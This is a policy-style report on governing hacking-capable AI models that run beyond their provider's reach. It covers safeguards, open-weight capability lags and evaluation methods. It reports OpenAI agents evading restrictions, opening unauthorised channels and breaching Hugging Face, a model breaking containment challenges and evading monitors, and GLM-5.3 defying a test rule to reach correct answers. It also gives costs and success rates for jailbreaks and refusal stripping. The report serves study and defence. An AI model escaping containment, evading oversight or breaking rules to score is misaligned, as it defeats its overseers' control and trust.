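# Governing cyber-capable AI that runs beyond its provider's reach

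## What is lost when the provider cannot see or update a model

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose language model that is good enough at programming and computer security to help someone break into computer systems. It can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or work through an intrusion step by step. Most people who use the strongest of these models do so over the internet, through a company, called the provider, that runs the model on servers it controls. The provider can read what users ask, block some of it, close accounts, change the model and switch it off.

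All of those powers depend on the provider being able to reach the model, and many models run where it cannot. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home. Governments and companies that hold secrets have reasons to want a model inside a network with no outside connection.

### Models, agents and hacking tools

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and they hold what the model knows, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Running the model is called inference. A computer takes the user's text (the prompt), does arithmetic on it with the weights, and produces an answer. This requires no contact with the developer, so someone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model offline.

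On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model joined to software, called scaffolding, that executes the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. With a command line and a network scanner, an agent can act on a real network. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although its 30 attack techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because its scaffolding let the model chain the stages of an attack together without a person directing each one.

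The scaffolding never belonged to the provider, so an attacker who swaps a hosted model for a local one keeps the rest of their tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that anyone can now download frameworks that do much the same job as this scaffolding.

The same tools serve legitimate work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes penetration testing as breaking into a system to find and exploit a real weakness. A tester with the owner's permission and an intruder without it both gain access, raise their privileges and move from machine to machine. Anthropic, explaining how it sorts cyber requests, says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user can claim in a prompt to have a signed contract, but the model has no way to check. The provider of a hosted service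 therefore has to look at the customer as well as the request, and checks on the customer are the hardest to carry over to a model running somewhere else.

### What a hosted service can do

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is the safeguard that depends least on the provider. Its effects are in the weights, so it requires no connection, logs or knowledge of the user. But jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, sometimes defeat it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, which is roughly the condition of a model running outside the provider's service. It also cautions that its fixed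 test prompts were built to beat older models, so those models' scores look worse than their everyday behaviour would. All such figures assume that the user leaves the weights unchanged. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its safeguards with enough further training.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the prompt, the answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. To use them, a provider must see the text and control the serving software, because the block happens between the model and the user. Some classifiers, called probes, read the model's intermediate calculations, so they must run inside the software that runs the model. A provider can replace a classifier quickly. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026,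 Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside it, but Casper and colleagues say that such filters are trivial for users to disable.

Account checks give a provider context that a prompt cannot. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber safeguards for customers who prove who they are. An individual needs a government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants the model's help with authorised break-ins must show evidence such as a testing accreditation, attest to background checks on its staff, and stay within a limit of 75 users. These checks work only if the provider has an account to attach the result to, and someone else can gain use of that account. Criminals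 whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's API key (the secret string that identifies a paying customer's software) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

By looking back over many conversations, usage monitoring catches misuse that a classifier judging one request misses. An attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its survey of safeguards. Monitoring needs stored records and usually people to read them. Anthropic restricts its verification scheme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags. With both records and reviewers, a provider can detect a good deal of misuse. Guru and colleagues, for example, analyzed 832 of the accounts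 that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in one year. OpenAI has added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and that stop a task if the agent appears to exceed its authority.

A ban stops only someone who still needs the service, and it does not recover anything the user has already obtained. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. By then the attackers had already broken into a small number of their roughly thirty targets.

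A provider can fully update or withdraw a model only if it controls every running copy. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown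 by 12:30 the next morning. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The episode also showed a limit of withdrawing a model. The government had acted on the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 identified software flaws and, in one case, demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi models are open-weight. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is correct, the dangerous capabilities shown in the report remained available in other models after Fable 5 was switched off, and nobody could have recalled downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

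Even the full set of safeguards can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Hosting a model gives the provider a chance to notice such failures and fix them for everyone at once. That chance is most of what is lost when the model moves out of the provider's reach.

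### Five places a model can run

Organisations have good reasons to give up a hosted service. Using one means sending data to the provider and trusting it not to misuse them, as the security blog Educated Guesswork points out. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because closed ones refused to help analyse the attackers' software. And a foreign government that saw Fable 5 withdrawn overnight on the US government's orders has reason to want a model that only it can turn off.

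In a hosted service, the provider runs everything. Users can run open weights on rented servers or their own hardware. A developer can place closed weights inside a customer's sealed network, where the customer runs the machines and the developer has no live connection. In a sovereign deployment, a state or its contractor controls the hardware, the data and the model's continued operation, whether the weights are open or closed.

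For "rented servers", the table assumes that the customer rents bare machines and installs the model. The host knows who pays and can shut the machines down, but it does not ordinarily read the prompts. The term also covers companies that sell answers from an open-weight model through their own interface, but these companies are providers and can run every safeguard above.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Open weights, rented servers | Open weights, owned hardware | Closed weights, sealed network | Sovereign deployment |
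|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Survives; provider controls it | Survives until the user strips it | Survives until the user strips it | Survives unless the customer can alter the weights | Survives unless the state can alter the weights and does |
| Classifiers | Survive; provider controls them | Optional; user can switch them off | Optional; user can switch them off | Survive if delivered with the model; customer's administrators can switch them off | Survive if the state wants them; state can switch them off |
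| Account checks | Survive; provider controls them | Host checks who rents, and can waive the check | None, unless the owner adds them | Customer checks its own staff, and can stop | State checks its own staff, and can stop |
| Usage monitoring | Survives; provider controls it | Only the user's own logs; user can switch them off | Only the owner's own logs; owner can switch them off | Customer's logs; customer can switch them off | State's logs; state can switch them off |
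| Bans | Survive; provider decides | Host can close the account; user can move elsewhere | None from outside | Customer can bar staff, and can let them back | State can bar staff, and can let them back |
| Updates | Survive; provider decides | User can decline them | Owner can decline them | Customer carries them in, and can decline | State can decline them |
| Withdrawal | Survives; provider can do it in hours | Host can stop its machines; copies survive | None | By contract or built-in lock; otherwise needs the customer's help | Only with the state's consent |

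In the two right-hand columns, responsibility for most of the safeguards passes from the provider to the deployer. A ministry or bank that runs a model for its own staff can do nearly everything a provider does, because it knows its users, controls the serving software and can keep logs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisations adopting open-weight models can assemble their own detection systems, and companies such as Meta and Google have published classifiers for this purpose. But the deployer sees only its own organisation's traffic, not the patterns a provider sees across thousands of customers, and behind an air gap it learns of a new jailbreak only when someone brings in the information.

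### Who might misuse the model

The table shows who can switch off a safeguard. This matters if that person also wants to misuse the model, and three situations are easy to confuse here.

The first case is a hostile user who owns the machine, such as a criminal running an open-weight model on a private server. Every local control is software that this user administers. Approval prompts, which make an agent wait for a person's consent before it acts, do not help either. Happe and colleagues call human approval a safety measure rather than a security measure, because a malicious operator can approve the attack. The only remaining protections are those the developer built into the weights and the victim's own defences. The ability of open models also matters most in this case. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months.

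An untrustworthy insider at a lawful deployer is much easier to control than a hostile user who runs the server. Suppose a defence contractor runs a model on its own servers and one engineer wants to use it against a former employer. The engineer has an account but does not run the server, so the contractor can limit what the model may reach, log what the engineer asks and close the account. It can use the same controls against an outsider with stolen staff credentials. These controls depend on separating the people who use the model from the people who administer it. If the insider is the only administrator, the contractor loses this protection because a hostile user controls the server.

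An agent can also exceed its task when nobody means any harm. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents doing internal cybersecurity research got around their restrictions, set up unauthorised communication channels and reached systems outside their test environment. This was how they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it had at the time against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the operator's existing controls would have been enough, without anyone outside the company watching. A lawful deployer has good reason to leave such controls on, and human approval is useful here because the person approving wants the agent to stay within bounds.

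The controls around an agent have to withstand its attempts to break or evade them. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that surround its own agents, including the proxies that filter outgoing traffic, and Astra broke 10 of them. OpenAI has further layers of containment behind those components, but a deployer who relies on a single filter would have less protection if it failed. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to, so a control that depends on reading the agent's reasoning may miss something.

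An insider or intruder who copies the weights of a lawfully deployed model out of a sealed network can put it beyond the deployer's control as well as the provider's. The copy can run on another machine, where the deployer's logs, approvals and network limits do not apply. For a closed model delivered to a customer's site, guarding the weights therefore matters as much as watching its users.

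## Measuring a model's hacking ability with its refusals removed

Whoever holds a model's weights decides whether it still refuses requests, which tools it can use and how long it runs. A test used to decide whether to publish or deliver weights therefore has to set up the model as the most dangerous person likely to obtain them would. Ordinary product testing imitates a typical customer's use, which may be enough for a hosted model because the provider can still correct it after release.

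Refusals can hide a model's hacking ability. A model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, and the difference appears only when someone removes the refusals. Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the task is worded. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests it was given, but none of the 10 tasks that involved building exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in) and stated no malicious purpose. Testing it with only the malicious requests would have made it look far safer than it is.

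### Testing for the worst user

OpenAI introduced a demanding version of this test in August 2025, while deciding whether to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as they could. They trained the finished model further on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, and let it write and run code during the training.

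They then compared the result with closed models, to see how near gpt-oss came to a dangerous level, and with open models, to see what its release would add to the tools attackers already have. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI rated below "High" for cybersecurity. The researchers also judged that gpt-oss was not a substantial advance over the best existing open models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

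Malicious fine-tuning goes further than removing refusals, because it also teaches the model new skills. Later testers have mostly not gone that far. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals in place. Anthropic removed the refusals from its successor, GLM-5.3, at a computing cost of about $4,400. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese report on those tests, some of the model's cyber scores fell by only a few percent. So an attacker who removes a model's refusals loses little of its ability. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss examined how much an attacker could gain by also training a model further on hacking.

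Developers have reported cyber results inconsistently. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, it published scores on two cyber benchmarks and released the weights only after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

For a fair comparison, the closed models also need their safeguards removed. CAISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. If it had left the safeguards on, the closed models would have stopped partway through some tasks, and GLM-5.2 would have looked closer to the frontier than it was.

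An attacker also chooses the model's budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Lyptus Research measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, meaning the length of task it can handle, counted in the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that the time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A test that stops early may therefore understate what the model can do.

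Finally, the test has to include whole attacks. Many benchmarks isolate one skill, such as exploiting a given flaw, but an intruder has to carry out many steps that depend on one another and recover when one fails. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of closed models on bounded tasks. But it completed none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

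### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. It used both kinds of test to estimate the capability lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a level of ability that a closed model has reached. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

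To test single skills, AISI used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished code). It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen need technical ability but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

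AISI tested whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. The one it describes most fully, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

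From these results, AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stall is also hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. The second problem looks easier for an attacker to fix, since better scaffolding could keep notes and divide the work, or a person could step in.

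Refusals barely affected the study. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These prices complicate comparisons at equal token counts, because an attacker could make about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help a good deal if the model fails partly by chance, but hardly at all if it always gets stuck in the same place.

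Within weeks another open model had gone further. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two governments' institutes tested it together before its weights were due to come out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one run out of 10. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It did far worse at exploiting browser flaws, a difference that a single number for "cyber capability" would hide. Given 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

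### GLM-5.3 and the estimates of the lag

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several organisations tested it over the next two months. They agree that it was the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time but differ on how far it trailed closed models.

CAISI's assessment of 17 September put the open model's lag behind US models at about four months. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*, an Italian report on the GLM-5.3 tests, gives some of the benchmark scores behind that estimate: 40.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI combined four benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, 400 extra points on the resulting scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher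 has about a 91% chance. CAISI estimated the lag by finding when US models passed the open model's position on the scale.

Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its skill at building exploits. Both were tested on ExploitBench, the public benchmark built on the same 41 V8 flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, which is smaller than the random error expected with this many attempts (about 2.3 points), so the two models are indistinguishable on this benchmark.

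On Anthropic's internal test of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero, and so did the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference of four successes is weak evidence by itself, but sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked alongside the model add some support. In one, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

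Anthropic sells closed models and gains commercially if people think open ones are dangerous. But CAISI sells no models, and counting back its estimated four months from August also gives April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

GLM-5.3 did less well in tests of whole attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed, at least once, three of 13 scenarios that Irregular had modelled on real incidents. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 had completed none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Among closed models, Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025,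 about eight months before GLM-5.3.

On its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of cyber ability, the Cyber ECI.

| Source | Open model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
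| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Combined benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. In one study of the same model, AISI got four months when it tested single skills and almost seven when it tested whole attacks. Even within single skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, as Epoch AI notes in its review of Mythos. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw at the start, so it measures only exploitation.

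How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. CAISI's ExploitBench score gives partial credit by counting how many of 16 milestones a model reaches for each flaw, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. In the later assessment of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's score, without ever reaching the last milestone. Anthropic's figures of 50 and 56 count only complete exploits, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's percentages.

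Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of general ability on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's software engineering results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model scored 75% against Mythos Preview's 90% on a public benchmark of bug fixes, but 42% against 80% on an unpublished CAISI benchmark. Differences in difficulty between the two benchmarks may also explain part of the wider gap. If the same pattern holds for hacking, estimates of open models' lag that rely heavily on public tests such as ExploitBench are too short.

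The result also depends on the date an analyst counts back from. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February 2026, around the release of Opus 4.6. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, gives March or April, which points to Mythos Preview. An analyst also has to decide whether a restricted model like Mythos Preview joins the frontier when selected partners receive it or only when the public can use something similar.

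An estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability cannot replace an estimate for cyber ability, and it is unclear which lag tends to be longer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models trailed by four months in general ability, and later found that they trailed by six to seven months in cyber ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose overall ability resembled that of a closed model from six months earlier and whose cyber ability resembled that of one from four months earlier.

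A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model that trails by L months has a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is about 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so the same lag meant an even larger gap.

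AISI warned in its July study that the lag did not predict whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 reproduced it on exploit development about four months later, at the short end of AISI's range, but was still well behind on Irregular's longer attacks. A four-month lag is therefore a prudent assumption for defenders worried about new exploits, while the evidence on complete, unaided intrusions suggests seven months or more.

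One recent result suggests that even this second gap may be closing. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing a WIRED article, reports that the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder network, where the model had to pass through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

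### What the scores leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders watching the network, no penalty for noisy actions, and a route to the goal that the designers put there. A good score shows that a model can attack a neglected network, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a bank with a security team.

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route. Its protections include software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These are closed models, tested with their safeguards off. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four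 to seven months, one would reach this level in 2027.

Conditions in Zero Energy still favoured the attacker. No people or AI systems responded to alarms, AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

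Other features of these tests understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a person who helps a model past the point where it stalls may get much further than the model does alone. Anthropic's sessions with GLM-5.3 come closer to that situation, but skilled researchers played the attacker, so the sessions cannot show what a novice would achieve.

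A model can score higher on a hacking test if it remembers the original code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of this code in training, so it could recall the original and compare. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of these it only confirmed what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is stored in the model's weights. In real software, the flaw is usually in the original too, so comparing the two versions would not reveal it. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, which suggests that memory distorts absolute scores more than it distorts the measured lag between open and closed models.

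In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Testers who check only the final answer would record these as successes. Irregular advises reading the model's reasoning and actions as well. The finding also matters to lawful deployers, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break the limits of an authorised job.

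Tests distinguish models less well as the models improve. In May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Once closed models score near 100%, they can improve without scoring higher, so an open model that catches up on the test may still be well behind in practice. The benchmarks CAISI used for GLM-5.3, with scores of 8% to 40%, leave more room for differences to show.

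By contrast, weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, makes the model look less capable than it is. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, a precaution worth copying whenever a tester hosts someone else's weights.

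All this supports a broader objection that a hacking score belongs to the whole system of model, scaffolding, budget and human operator, and that testers are wrong to assign it to the model alone. Lyptus's threefold gain from a larger budget is good evidence of this. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Aisle, a security firm, claims its agent system beats Mythos in several tests, although Aisle has a product to sell. If the objection is right, a developer could test an open-weight model with mediocre tools, find it harmless and publish it, and someone else could then make it dangerous by attaching better tools.

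The choice of model still makes a large difference. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successors never failed in a completed run. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's scenarios, and GLM-5.3 solved three. Good scaffolding may raise a model's score somewhat, but these tests provide no evidence that it makes a weak model equal to a strong one. Testers can meet the objection by reporting the tools, budget and amount of human help with each score, and by retesting a published model when better tools appear.

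## Limits that can be trained into the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that go with every copy are those trained into it. Developers have tried four: teaching the model to refuse, keeping hazardous material out of its training data, erasing knowledge after training, and training the model so that later changes don't restore an ability.

Casper and colleagues, including several AISI researchers, reviewed these methods in a March 2026 paper on 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models. They think a developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning (further training on examples the attacker chooses) too much trouble to be worth it. To judge a method, one therefore needs to know what resources an attacker needs to defeat it and how much useful ability the model loses for everyone else.

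### Refusal training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trained refusals into Beam, its first open-weight model. One model read the company's safety policy together with a request and wrote several candidate answers, including its reasoning. An automated judge threw out answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection trained a dedicated safety model on these answers without showing it the policy, so it had to supply the principles itself. The company then used reinforcement learning to reward the safety model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and merged the resulting behaviour into Beam.

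In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 65.2% for GLM-5.3 and 36.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The training also made Beam turn away people with legitimate questions. Across all the sensitive subjects tested, it complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and 70.8% of those that were permissible but looked doubtful, which would include many questions from network defenders. Reinforcement learning raised the safety model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The later merging step partly reversed both changes.

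An attacker can often get an answer without changing the weights by trying repeatedly, and on a private machine nobody would notice the attempts. Gray Swan, a security company that Reflection hired, ran an automated attacker against Beam with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts rarely worked in the cyber scenarios, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most of them.

An attacker who holds the weights can also remove the refusals altogether. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks down that range by technique, with 50 trials of each. A technique that needs only a prompt worked 64% of the time, one that needs control over how the model runs worked 92% of the time, and a copy of the model with its refusals removed complied every time. Anthropic reports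 that none of this succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. But Anthropic's customers can't try the last two techniques, because they don't hold the weights, so only the 64% figure can be used to compare GLM-5.3's refusals with those of a hosted model.

Press reports differ on what the stripped copy of GLM-5.3 cost to make because Anthropic gave two figures. Its own work took about 2,200 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour) and cost about $4,400. In a footnote, it estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards, according to ITmedia, it refused about 2%, 3% and 12% on three public sets of such requests. Its science scores stayed the same.

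These are small sums for an organised criminal group. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a cyber range with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so $1,200 would pay for about 26 attempts. The money also only has to be spent once, because whoever strips a model of its limits can share the file.

The figure of over 90% probably overstates how reliably GLM-5.3 originally refused. Reflection's tests, in which about half the conversations used adversarial tactics, found a refusal rate of only 65.2% for cyber requests. A developer that quotes a refusal rate should say how hard the testers tried to get around the refusals.

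A model can also lose its refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, so a bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own software should repeat the refusal tests afterwards. Compressing the model to fit smaller machines can also impair safety, so the bank should repeat the tests after that too. Reflection found little change when Beam was compressed. Two compressed versions refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests across all subjects, against 88.9% for the full model.

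Refusal training is still worth having for a lawful deployer, whose staff can send prompts but cannot change the weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusals are easy to remove because the ability underneath them is still there. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring the ability at all. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Before this stage, the developer runs classifiers over the data and deletes material on the hazardous subject. Casper and colleagues favour acting this early because models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove later.

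The best results so far are in biology. Filtering training data has greatly reduced what models know about biological threats, and some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights). One project, led by Kyle O'Brien, used less than 1% of the model's training compute for filtering, but its crude filter also removed many harmless documents.

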